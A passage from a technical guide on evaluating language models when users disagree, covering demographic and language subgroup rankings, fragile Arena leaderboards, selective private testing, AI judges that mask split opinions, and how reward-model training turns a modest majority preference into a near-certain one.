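With 50 votes, the estimate moves two-thirds of the way back to the average. This is sensible if the 40% was mostly due to chance, but a small group that really dislikes the new version will seem to like it more than it does. Partial pooling can't make up for missing votes, so if a group matters, the evaluator should recruit more people from it and report the range of plausible values as well as the estimate.

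Rankings will differ between groups by chance, even if the groups have the same preferences. To estimate by how much, the evaluator randomly reassigns the group labels among raters, keeping the groups the same size, then recomputes each group's ranking and measures how far the models move from their places in the overall ranking. A few hundred repetitions show how much movement sampling error alone produces. If models move 2.8 places on average in the real groups and 2.5 in the shuffled ones, nearly all of the movement is chance. All of a rater's votes have to keep the same label in each shuffle, because one person's votes tend to resemble each other.

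### Age, ethnicity and politics

The most thorough study of demographic groups so far comes from Prolific's HUMAINE project. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) analyzed an earlier stage of the project, which covered 28 models and 23,404 participants in Britain and the United States. They recruited people in 22 strata (groups filled to a planned size): six by age, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation. One person could belong to several.

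Participants chose their own topic and wrote at least three messages. Each message went to two unnamed models at once, so both responded to the same conversation. Participants then compared the models on the project's four dimensions and named an overall winner. An AI model checked for low-effort input, and Prolific removed fewer than 1.6% of participants after repeated warnings. The study collected 23,978 comparisons, just over one per participant, with five judgements in each, for a total of 119,890 judgements.

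To estimate the groups, the researchers extended the Bradley–Terry model. For each rater they calculated the advantage of model A over model B as

η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B)/√3

Each adjustment is the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group, divided by √3 to keep the total on the same scale as a single number. The chance that A wins is e^η/(e^η + e^(−η) + ν), and the chance of a tie is ν/(e^η + e^(−η) + ν), where ν is larger for dimensions on which people often declare ties. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the votes support a larger difference. Because the formula has separate terms for age, ethnicity and politics, analysts can attribute a preference to age even though every young participant also has an ethnicity and a political view.

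Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Petrova and colleagues then measured how far each model's rank within a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants.

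The study doesn't report how much rankings would shift by chance alone. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so an average model appeared in only about 130 to 190. Without pooling, its win rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or nearly 30 points on the leaderboard scale, and many lower-ranked models were too close together for the study to distinguish. Some of the movement must therefore be chance. But the strata were similar in size, so chance doesn't easily explain why age groups differed about twice as much as the others. The evidence that age matters is fairly good, but the figure of 2.8 places is probably too high.

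The reason for the age difference is also uncertain. Participants picked their own topics, most often health, sports and technology. Older participants may have asked about different topics than younger ones, in which case a 60-year-old and a 25-year-old who ask the same question might well agree. An evaluator can check this by comparing age groups within one topic.

Combinations of traits are harder still to check. The formula assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The researchers tested this on tie rates and found that combinations accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits. The largest deviation was 8.5 percentage points, for a combination of ethnicity and politics in Britain. But one such group, Black supporters of Reform UK, had only 26 observations, and with so few, a tie rate of about 10% has a standard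 error of about 6 percentage points.

The share of ties also varied widely between questions. People declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when they named the overall winner. Perhaps the models were equally trustworthy, or perhaps a chat about a topic such as football gave participants no chance to judge this. Either way, only about a third of the comparisons distinguish the models on trust, so group differences on trust are even less certain than the overall ones. Petrova and colleagues recommend using specially designed conversations to assess such qualities. Older participants declared somewhat more ties overall, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group.

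### Small differences between people, larger ones between groups

Prolific later reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge. This figure and the shift of 2.8 places by age measure different things, so they need not conflict.

The 1% comes from how much raters write in optional comments, which Prolific uses as a measure of engagement. Prolific also compared demographic groups by pattern of judgement, such as preferring one response on every dimension or only on some, and found an association between group and pattern of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Neither figure measures which model people choose, so the two figures don't establish Prolific's broader claim that demographics "barely move what people prefer". In the same report, DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship rank three to four places higher in the United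 States than in Britain, while Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models rank three to four places higher in Britain.

A trait can also be a weak predictor of one person's vote and still change a group's ranking. Suppose two equally large groups compare a new version with an old one, and the new version wins 55% of votes in the first group and 45% in the second. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in votes, because the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the variance of a single vote is 0.25. Someone who guessed a person's vote from their group would be right only 55% of the time. Yet the new version leads by 35 points on the leaderboard scale in the first group and trails by 35 in the second. The leading developers' best models were closer together than that in March 2026, so a difference that large could easily reorder them.

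Prolific gives the same explanation, that small personal tendencies add up over thousands of raters. So a developer shouldn't use a customer's age to guess which style of reply they want, but should still recruit raters of all ages.

Prolific hopes to find better groups by looking at how people judge. For the pairs of models with the most comparisons, win rates differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between patterns of judgement. Large differences are unsurprising, though, because Prolific works out the pattern from the same ratings that determine the winner. An evaluator also can't recruit people by a pattern that appears only after they have judged. Prolific acknowledges this and is asking past participants to complete psychological questionnaires, which could provide a way to group people before they judge.

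### Different languages, or just small groups?

Language is an obvious trait to check because it usually appears in the data. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a single ranking hides deep disagreement between speakers of different languages. They studied 89,193 votes with a winner and 19,375 ties from Arena (formerly LMArena), covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted an overall Bradley–Terry ranking and 388 rankings for groups of at least 50 votes, formed by language, language family, task and combinations of these.

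Moondra and colleagues conclude that what looks like noise in the votes is a mixture of groups with consistent but conflicting preferences. Of the votes with a winner, 72.28% cancel out, meaning another vote on the same pair of models went the other way (the abstract gives "nearly two-thirds"). Rankings also vary between languages. In the rankings for language families, the five best models overall are on average 5 to 14 places from their overall rank. Grok-4, third overall, comes last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. The paper also compares how many votes each ranking covers. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough probability, and the chart of this comparison marks a threshold of 65%. Five of the group rankings together cover over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%.

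The cancellation doesn't support this conclusion. If the more popular model in a pair wins a share p of the votes, 2(1 − p) of the votes cancel, which is 72% when p is 64%. As with the wedding speeches, such a split can arise even if all users are alike and each wavers between the two models. Arena's data don't show who cast each vote, so nobody can use repeat votes to tell wavering from firm disagreement, as Moondra and colleagues admit. Arena also tends to match models of similar strength, which increases cancellation whatever users want.

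The differences between languages are also weak evidence, because many of the groups are tiny. Linking 52 models takes at least 51 comparisons, so a group with 50 votes can't connect them all. The researchers mention that in Italian creative writing there were votes between Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini, and between o3 and a Nova model, but none between a model in one pair and a model in the other. The fitted ranking still put all four in order. If a model wins all of its few votes, a higher score always fits better, so the computer stops at an arbitrary high value.

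Small groups get widely spread scores even if their members choose at random, but Moondra and colleagues treat a wide spread as a sign that a group's members agree. They also test each ranking on the same votes they used to fit it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores will closely match the 50 votes it was fitted to, even if it would not predict the next 50.

Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with groups formed at random, whose scores were much less spread out. This would be strong evidence that group size doesn't explain the spread if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't state how the researchers drew them or how many votes each contained. The ten task categories divide the same votes into far fewer, larger groups, and their rankings behaved much like the overall one, as one would expect if group size explains the spread. The researchers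 also show that the share of a language's votes covered by the overall ranking hardly depends on how many votes that language has. But small samples would scatter more widely around the same average by chance, so group size could still explain the spread.

A simpler explanation for the result about five rankings is that a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it, even one from another language and task. One set of five consists of the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian domain knowledge, so a vote on an English poem counts if the Arabic code ranking predicts it. Two opposite rankings with widely spaced scores would cover every possible vote, since one of them always places the winner above the loser. Five random orders would do about as well as the five rankings in the paper. Each has a 50% chance of placing the winner above the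 loser, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or 96.9%.

The paper also lists six models that supposedly satisfy about twice as many voters as the overall top six, but it measures satisfaction differently for the two lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first in both, yet on its own it satisfies 16.2% of voters in one and 10.6% in the other.

Moondra and colleagues also claim that the 50 best models are practically indistinguishable. They note that only 50 points separated these models on Arena's website in May 2026, and convert this to a 53% chance that the first beats the fiftieth. Their conversion uses the natural exponent e, but their main text defines the scale with base 10, on which 50 points means 57%. Only base 10 fits their own data. The 52 models in their ranking span 277 points, so with e the best model would have at most a 67% chance against the worst, yet they report that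 the overall ranking gives the winner at least a 70% chance in about 10% of votes. Published descriptions of the scale on Arena's website conflict, so the 50 points there could mean either 53% or 57%. Even 53% isn't a tie, since about 1,100 direct votes would be enough to distinguish it from 50%. In the ranking that Moondra and colleagues fitted, the first and fiftieth models are 268 points apart, which gives the first an 82% chance of winning.

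Language may still matter. Models write some languages better than others, and a model with clumsy Thai will rank lower among Thai speakers even if they want the same things as everyone else. To measure the differences, a researcher could fit a separate ranking for each language to half of its votes, with partial pooling, and use it to predict the other half. If these rankings predict no better than the overall one, the data don't show a difference between languages. If they predict better, and rankings fitted to random groups of the same size don't, there is a real difference between languages.

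### When a few votes decide the order

Before explaining why two groups have different leaders, an evaluator should check whether removing a few votes would change either leader. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a quick way to do this. The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the few votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and fits the scores again to confirm that the order changes. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader.

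| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the order of two versions of GPT-4, from November 2023 and January 2024, depended on two people's votes. The November version ranked second because it had lost once to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7b, ranked 45th. In a Bradley–Terry fit, less likely defeats count more. If a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss in an even contest. Neither vote compared the two GPT-4 versions with each other, which is another reason to compare versions directly.

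Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is less fragile because experts judged carefully designed questions. That may help, but MT-bench also has only six models, and the researchers' analysis shows that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. The basketball result supports this simpler explanation, since removing 0.016% of the games changes the leader even though nobody disputes who won each game. Fragility of this kind mainly shows that two competitors are almost level. It would take far more than two votes removed at random to reverse their order.

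An evaluator can run the same check on each subgroup and read the votes that decide the order, though an unusual vote may still be sincere. If a handful of votes determines which version leads in a group, the honest result to report for that group is a tie.

Arena now makes such ties easier to see by listing a raw rank and a rank spread next to each score. The spread is the range of places a model could occupy given the statistical uncertainty. According to Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, the company publishes its code for computing rankings, has logged every change of method since July 2025, and releases a fraction of its votes. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the analysis, including the test of languages described above.

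### Selecting a model for one public

A high rank may fail to carry over to other users because of statistical uncertainty, but also because developers can choose which model to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 such versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

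Choosing the best of several scores produces a gain even if all the versions are identical, because the highest score usually includes some good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The reported range for each score was about 20 points either way. If these are 95% ranges, the typical error is around 11 points. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21.

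When the versions really differ, the gain can be larger, but part of it is a real improvement as judged by Arena's voters. Two variants of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also simulated this case but describe the result inconsistently. In one passage, 10 variants raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another, 20 variants raise it by about 50.

Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model that a company actually releases. It also disputed that submitting several variants automatically gives an advantage, according to the news site The Decoder. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that this misses the main point, since companies can still test dozens of models and leave the weaker scores unpublished. Luck still inflates the published score somewhat if Arena includes votes from the private test. Counting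 only new votes, collected after the company has made its choice, would remove that inflation.

A company that picks the favorite of Arena's visitors out of 27 versions gets a model that suits those visitors. This second effect matters more for other groups of users, and new votes from the same public wouldn't remove it. Training on Arena data has a similar result. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a training set from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test with prompts from the site. The model improved little on other tasks. The researchers estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%.

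LMArena explains in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Several of the critics work for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they describe, and they disclose that the study began when one of Cohere's own models seemed to appear too rarely. Readers don't need to trust the critics' motives to accept their test with two copies, because choosing the best of several scores tends to inflate the result whoever does it. The same applies inside a company, so a developer who tries ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest win rate should measure that candidate again with new votes, preferably from people who had no part in choosing it.

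### Reweighting the result to the target users

Once the evaluator has an estimate for each group, they can combine the estimates by weighting each group by its share of the target users, as in the example with coders, writers and advice seekers. Petrova and colleagues based their weights on census data, so their overall ranking represents the adult public of the two countries better than the raw votes would. A company whose customers are mostly accountants needs different weights.

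Reweighting has a price in precision. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters are over 55, but 40% of the target users are. Each older rater then has to count four times and each younger one two-thirds of a time. With one vote per person, the effective number of votes is

(sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights) = 1,000²/(100 × 16 + 900 × 0.44) ≈ 500

The evaluator has paid for 1,000 votes but gets the precision of about 500. Recruiting 400 older raters from the start would have been better. The weights also correct only for traits the evaluator recorded. If the older raters are all enthusiasts who signed up online, counting each of their votes four times gives more influence to people who aren't typical of older users.

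An evaluator can reweight by prompt as well as by person. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a method that gives every prompt its own set of model scores and then combines them for any chosen collection of prompts, such as one person's chat history or a company's typical requests. To combine them, the method averages the win rates for each pair of models and fits a new Bradley–Terry ranking to the averages. Averaging the scores directly would give a different result. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of beating another on coding prompts and a 40% chance on writing prompts, and a company has equally many of each. The average win rate is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. The separate leads are 241 and −70 points, and averaging them would give a lead of 85 points and a predicted win rate of 62%.

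This suits a developer who has many customer prompts but few customer votes. But if the votes behind the scores come from a public website, the ranking predicts what that site's visitors would choose for those prompts, which may not be what the developer's customers want.

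## Using an AI judge where people disagree

A company with thousands of customer prompts can't ask its customers to vote on all of them. An AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses in place of a human rater, can process them quickly. In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), three freely downloadable models each made 5,000 judgements on a single workstation in 49 to 122 minutes. The verdicts are useful only if they match what the target users would have chosen, so the evaluator checks them against human votes. When users disagree, however, the usual check gives the highest score to a judge whose verdicts hide the disagreement.

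### Setting up and checking a judge

The evaluator gives the judge the user's request, both responses and a criterion, and asks for A, B or a tie. Because the order of the responses can affect the verdict, a careful evaluator asks again with the responses swapped and counts a win only if the judge picks the same response both times. Jha's three judges reversed their choice after a swap on 45%, 25% and 24% of pairs. The answer format also mattered: when one judge answered with a bare digit instead of a structured record, only 47% of 500 verdicts stayed the same.

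To validate the judge, the evaluator has people rate a sample of the same items, usually takes the majority's choice as the correct label, and counts how often the judge matches it. Agreement tends to be high when the question is narrow and lower when it is about overall preference. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether responses broke particular rules. Two people labeled each of 90 responses, and their labels matched the judge's 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts gave their overall preference between a trained model and a reference model on each of 100 samples. The majority vote of three AI judges matched the experts' majority 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, while Claude Sonnet 4 alone matched it 50% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08.

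Measured agreement depends on how ties are counted. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time on general chat. According to *MindTailor* (2026), two people in that same study agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as a third answer, but 81% when the researchers left ties out.

The choice of raters matters too. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. All three AI judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The effect is small, and in Jha's planned main analysis, two of the three differences could be zero. But a developer who validates a judge against crowd workers doesn't know how well it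 agrees with, say, the doctors who will use the product.

### How a perfect score can hide a split

Suppose that on every prompt in a test, 60% of users prefer the new version's response and 40% prefer the old one's. The table compares a judge that always picks the majority's choice with a judge that picks each response as often as users do.

| | Always picks the majority's choice | Picks in proportion to users' votes |
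|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 60% |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen user | 60% | 52% |
| Reported win rate of the new version | 100% | 60% |

The judge in the first column scores higher on both measures of agreement, but it would lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that the new version wins every time, whereas the other judge gives the correct win rate.

A judge that matches the majority on every prompt can still pick the wrong version overall. Suppose 55% of users prefer the new version on each of 60 prompts, and 90% prefer the old version on each of the other 40. The new version's true win rate is 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 10% = 37%, but the judge would pick it on 60 of the 100 prompts, giving it a 60% win rate.

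Some evaluators compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this with 1,994 items and three human ratings for each. The human raters had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another, and the paper counts a judge as "human-like" if its kappa is close to this. But in the table's example, two randomly chosen users agree only 52% of the time, so the judge that always sides with the majority would appear better than a human rater.

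A judge can also agree with people about as often as they agree with each other, yet make different mistakes. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted AI responses by what happened to a claim after a user disputed it. Its kappa with a human rater was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people, and the paper suggests that the fine distinctions are much of the difficulty. But when both people chose the same one of the four categories, the judge chose it only 45% of the time. It matched them 85% of the time once the researchers reduced the categories to keeping or dropping the claim. So the judge had trouble with distinctions on which people agreed, which the two kappas alone do not show. It is better to report a judge's agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they split.

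The majority label is unreliable on items where users disagree. If 60% of users prefer A and the evaluator asks three of them, most of the three will prefer B 35% of the time. In those cases, the check penalizes a judge for choosing the response that most users prefer.

### What judges do on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues, who studied why raters disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also ran an AI judge on these pairs, using ArenaHard's judging instructions. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner.

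| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge named a winner as often when raters disagreed as when they agreed, so its verdicts did not reveal disagreement. It named a winner much less often when most raters had declared a tie, so it could recognize similar responses. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often when raters disagreed, except where some significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other.

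Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when raters diverge on a pair of responses. That is reasonable for an even split, but a pair also counts as diverging if three raters prefer A and one prefers B, and a tie would misrepresent those votes. The judge needs some way to report how large the split is.

The judge also favored particular policies. When raters disagreed about whether complying with a request was better than refusing it, the judge picked the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both responses were refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time against those that didn't, while those that clearly stated an inability to comply won 22%. In a separate test with ambiguous requests, responses that covered several readings scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.94 for responses that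 asked the user to clarify. A new version of a model that asks more clarifying questions could therefore score lower even if many users like the change.

These figures don't show whether most raters also preferred compliance. If they did, the judge's verdicts matched the majority view and hid the minority's. If the raters were evenly split, the preference came from the judge.

Zhang and colleagues then examined WildBench, a test in which an AI judge scores responses to about 1,000 prompts from real users. They ranked the prompts with a model trained to predict disagreement and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of these, the issue was whether to comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge always preferred compliance. Eight involved an ambiguous request. In six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and that response lost in five.

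The result for compliance is fairly convincing even with only 21 prompts. A judge that chose compliance 87% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of choosing it on all of them. The result for clarification is much weaker, because a judge choosing at random would reject the clarifying response in at least five of six cases 11% of the time. The researchers also identified the disagreements by reading the prompts and responses, not by collecting votes on them.

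The experiments date from the time of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. More recent studies address somewhat different questions, and their results are mixed. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Both people and judges could declare ties. Even the most consistent judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the responses swapped places, and the judges' preferences about ad placement differed systematically from people's. After training on other votes from the study, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, predicted the human votes better than all eight judges.

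This is good evidence that a newer judge can miss a learnable preference, since random halves of the human data gave nearly the same ranking of positions. It is weaker evidence about cases where users disagree, because the 18,576 human judgements provide only one vote per comparison on each question. When a judge disagrees with that vote, nobody can tell whether it made a mistake or whether other users would have agreed with it.

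*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found more encouraging results when it asked models and people about court opinions and allowed the answer "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. For most models, the most common mismatch with people was that one side was uncertain, rather than that the two gave opposite answers. The questions were about interpreting texts rather than about taste, but the results suggest that an AI judge may express doubt on roughly the right questions if given the option.

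Asking an AI judge to choose between two answers may also encourage firm verdicts. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) used tasks without a consensus, including moral dilemmas, and compared AI judges' labels with the spread of human labels. Judges that chose between two answers were further from the human spread than judges that assessed one answer at a time.

### When one rater accepts several answers

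A single rater may also consider more than one rating reasonable because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong AI judge.

Suppose 100 people are asked whether a comment is toxic. Forty would accept only "yes", 30 would accept only "no", and 30 consider both answers reasonable. If these last 30 must choose one answer and all pick "no", the majority label is "no", by 60 to 40. Yet 70 people would accept "yes", so a website that removes any comment most people would accept calling toxic should remove this one. The usual check compares an AI judge's answer with the majority label, so it would mark a judge that answers "yes" as wrong.

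The forced answers don't reveal this, because the same 60 to 40 result would appear if nobody considered both answers reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't determine which sets of answers people would accept unless the form provides an option for every possible set, such as a clearly defined "maybe". They recommend adding such an option or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. When raters in the example mark every reasonable answer, the shares are 70% for "yes" and 60% for "no". The judge rates the comment in the same way, and the evaluator adds up the squared differences between its shares and people's. A judge with 40% for "yes" and 60% for "no" has an error of 0.3² = 0.09, although its shares match the forced answers.

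Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On the toxicity task, the standard check ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small agreed with people most often on whether to remove or keep a comment, which is the measure that mattered for filtering. Claude was 30% worse on that measure.

This result depends on an assumption about how many of the people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other, because the existing data contained only forced answers. In the example above, this is 30 of the 60 who said "no", or 50%. The researchers repeated the analysis for a range of values based on the judges' behavior, which varied widely. When judges rated the fluency of summaries, for instance, the share ranged from 10% to 53%. The experiments show that the standard check can fail badly if people differ from judges in this respect,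 but they don't show how often people do differ. A developer can find out by collecting both kinds of rating on a small sample. In the simulations, 100 items were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

In pairwise comparisons, the equivalent of "maybe" is a clearly defined tie. It lets a person record that either response would do, but it doesn't help when half of the users firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, because none of them would declare a tie.

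### Checking whether a judge can report a split

To validate an AI judge on items where users disagree, the evaluator needs several human ratings per item. Ratings from five target users on each of 200 prompts would be a reasonable start, provided the evaluator keeps every vote instead of only the majority's choice.

The evaluator can then ask the judge what share of users would prefer each response, and compare its estimates with the votes. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

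D = Σ h × ln(h/j)

where h is the share of people who chose an answer, j is the judge's estimate, and the sum runs over all the answers. If people split 60 to 40, an estimate of 55 to 45 gives D = 0.005 and an estimate of 90 to 10 gives 0.31. An estimate of 100 to 0 gives an infinite value, so the measure strongly penalizes a judge that rules out what some people chose. When only forced answers are available, Guerdan and colleagues find that this version, with the human shares first, often works best for choosing a judge.

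Comparing only average ratings can hide disagreement among people. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) measures a model's disagreement with programmers partly by how far its rating is from their average on a six-point scale. If half of the programmers choose 1 and half choose 6, a model that answers 3 is only half a point from the average, although no programmer chose 3. The paper also compares the full distributions of ratings, which reveals this mismatch.

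Five votes are too few to check the judge's estimate for a single prompt, so the evaluator has to combine prompts. For example, they can take all the prompts where the judge predicts that about 60% of users will prefer one response, and check whether about 60% of the votes were for that response.

Asking the same AI judge ten times is not a substitute for asking ten users, because repeated answers show how much the judge's verdicts vary, which may have little to do with how users differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. *Rating Roulette*, by Haldar and Hockenmaier, also found that judges' scores vary considerably between runs. To capture how users differ, developers can train a judge so that its probabilities match the spread of human ratings, as *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes.

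A developer can also show the judge some human votes. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), judges agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels when they saw individual ratings for the same prompt. That test had only 30 prompts with two responses each, and in one condition the judges saw human labels for the response they were rating. To test whether the judge can predict new votes, a developer has to withhold the votes on the response being rated.

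Judges should be able to declare ties, but evaluators shouldn't read every tie as divided opinion. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) recorded ties in about 24% to 45% of comparisons between search results, and attributed them to judges changing their choice when the order of the results changed. Nearly a third of the comparisons between the best passage and an unacceptable one were tied for this reason. Recording separately whether the judge rated the responses equal, predicted that users would disagree, or changed its choice when the order changed is therefore useful.

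If the developer knows what different users want, the judge can compare the responses once for each type of user. *JudgeProfile* (2026) offers some support for this. On pairs selected for disagreement, 21 AI judges agreed on the overall winner 49.8% of the time and on the responses' attributes 84.3% of the time. For seven human raters, the figures were 57.6% and 92.8%. Many disagreements therefore seem to arise because judges largely agree about the attributes but weigh them differently, and the judge can use a description of the user to decide how to weigh them. "Wants code to paste without explanation" is more useful than "aged 30", since age is a poor predictor of what one person will choose. The evaluator still has to check each description against votes from real users of that type.

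### Whether to remove divisive prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose removing prompts from AI-judged tests when people disagree about which response is better. This prevents the judge from penalizing a developer for a reasonable policy, such as having the model ask for clarification. It also makes the score easier to interpret, because most people would recognize a win on the remaining prompts as a win.

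The objection to removing these prompts is that users differ most on them, and the new version's responses may have changed mainly there. Suppose the new version refuses more requests for medical advice, which make up 200 of the 1,000 test prompts. On each of those 200, 65% of users prefer the old version's response. On the other 800, the new version's responses are about as good as before and win half of the time. The table shows the results that different tests would give.

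| Test | Win rate of the new version |
|---|---|
| Votes from all users on all prompts | 47% |
| Divisive prompts removed | 50% |
| All prompts kept, with a judge that always sides with the majority on the 200 | 40% |

Removal makes the loss disappear, while the majority-following judge more than triples it. The developer can't tell from either result that 35% of users prefer the new policy.

Finding the divisive prompts is also difficult. The model that Zhang and colleagues used on WildBench had scored 0.65 at recognizing divided pairs in HelpSteer2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It would therefore miss many divided pairs and flag some on which people agree. An evaluator also cannot rely on looking for models of similar quality. Jha found that experts and crowd workers differed on about half of the pairs in MultiPref, both when the two models were closely matched and when they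 were far apart, although this figure includes pairs on which the two experts disagreed with each other. Whether a prompt is divisive also depends on the responses. If every earlier model complied with a request, users may have had little to disagree about until a new version refused it.

Removing divisive prompts is therefore reasonable for a public test that claims to measure only what nearly everyone agrees on, if the test's owners publish the list of removed prompts. A developer choosing between two versions would do better to move those prompts into a separate set and collect human votes on them. In the example, the AI judge could evaluate the other 800 prompts, and five target users could vote on each of the 200 divisive ones. The developer would then see that the model hasn't changed much elsewhere, but that users prefer the old medical responses by about 65 to 35.

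## Training a model on conflicting feedback

Developers can also use votes on divisive prompts to train the next version of the model. However, standard training can turn a modest majority preference into a near-certain choice, so the model almost never gives the response a large minority prefers. The usual measures of training progress may then show a clear improvement even though many users are worse off.

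### Where the split is lost

Suppose a model gives responses A and B to a prompt equally often, and 60% of users prefer A while 40% prefer B. The developer collects votes, reduces the votes on each pair of responses to one label, trains a reward model on the labels, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

The reward model gives each response a score. If d is the reward gap, A's score minus B's, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

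σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, on a scale where a gap of 1 equals about 174 leaderboard points. If a share p of the labels favors A, the scores that fit the labels best have a gap of

d = ln(p/(1 − p))

When the developer keeps every vote, p is 0.6 and the gap is ln(1.5), or about 0.41. One can recover the 60% from this gap, so no information has been lost yet.

Labeling each prompt by majority vote exaggerates the preference for the more popular response. Suppose users split 60/40 in favor of A on many similar prompts. With five raters per prompt, 68% of the majority labels favor A, and the reward gap grows to 0.77. Adding raters makes the distortion worse, because the majority of a large group nearly always picks A and the labels then look unanimous. One vote per prompt would preserve the 60/40 split on average, but would not show how users split on any single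 prompt. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates that estimating the split on one pair to within 10 points, with 95% confidence, can take up to 97 votes.

The largest loss comes when the developer trains the language model. Training raises the average reward but penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, the version before this step. The developer sets the strength of the penalty with a number β. The best possible result under this rule is

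probability of a response ∝ reference probability × e^(reward/β)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(d/β). With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.41, this factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the trained model gives A about 98 times in 100.

| | Every vote kept | Majority of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that favor A | 60% | 68% |
| Reward gap | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Trained model gives A | 98.3% | 99.95% |

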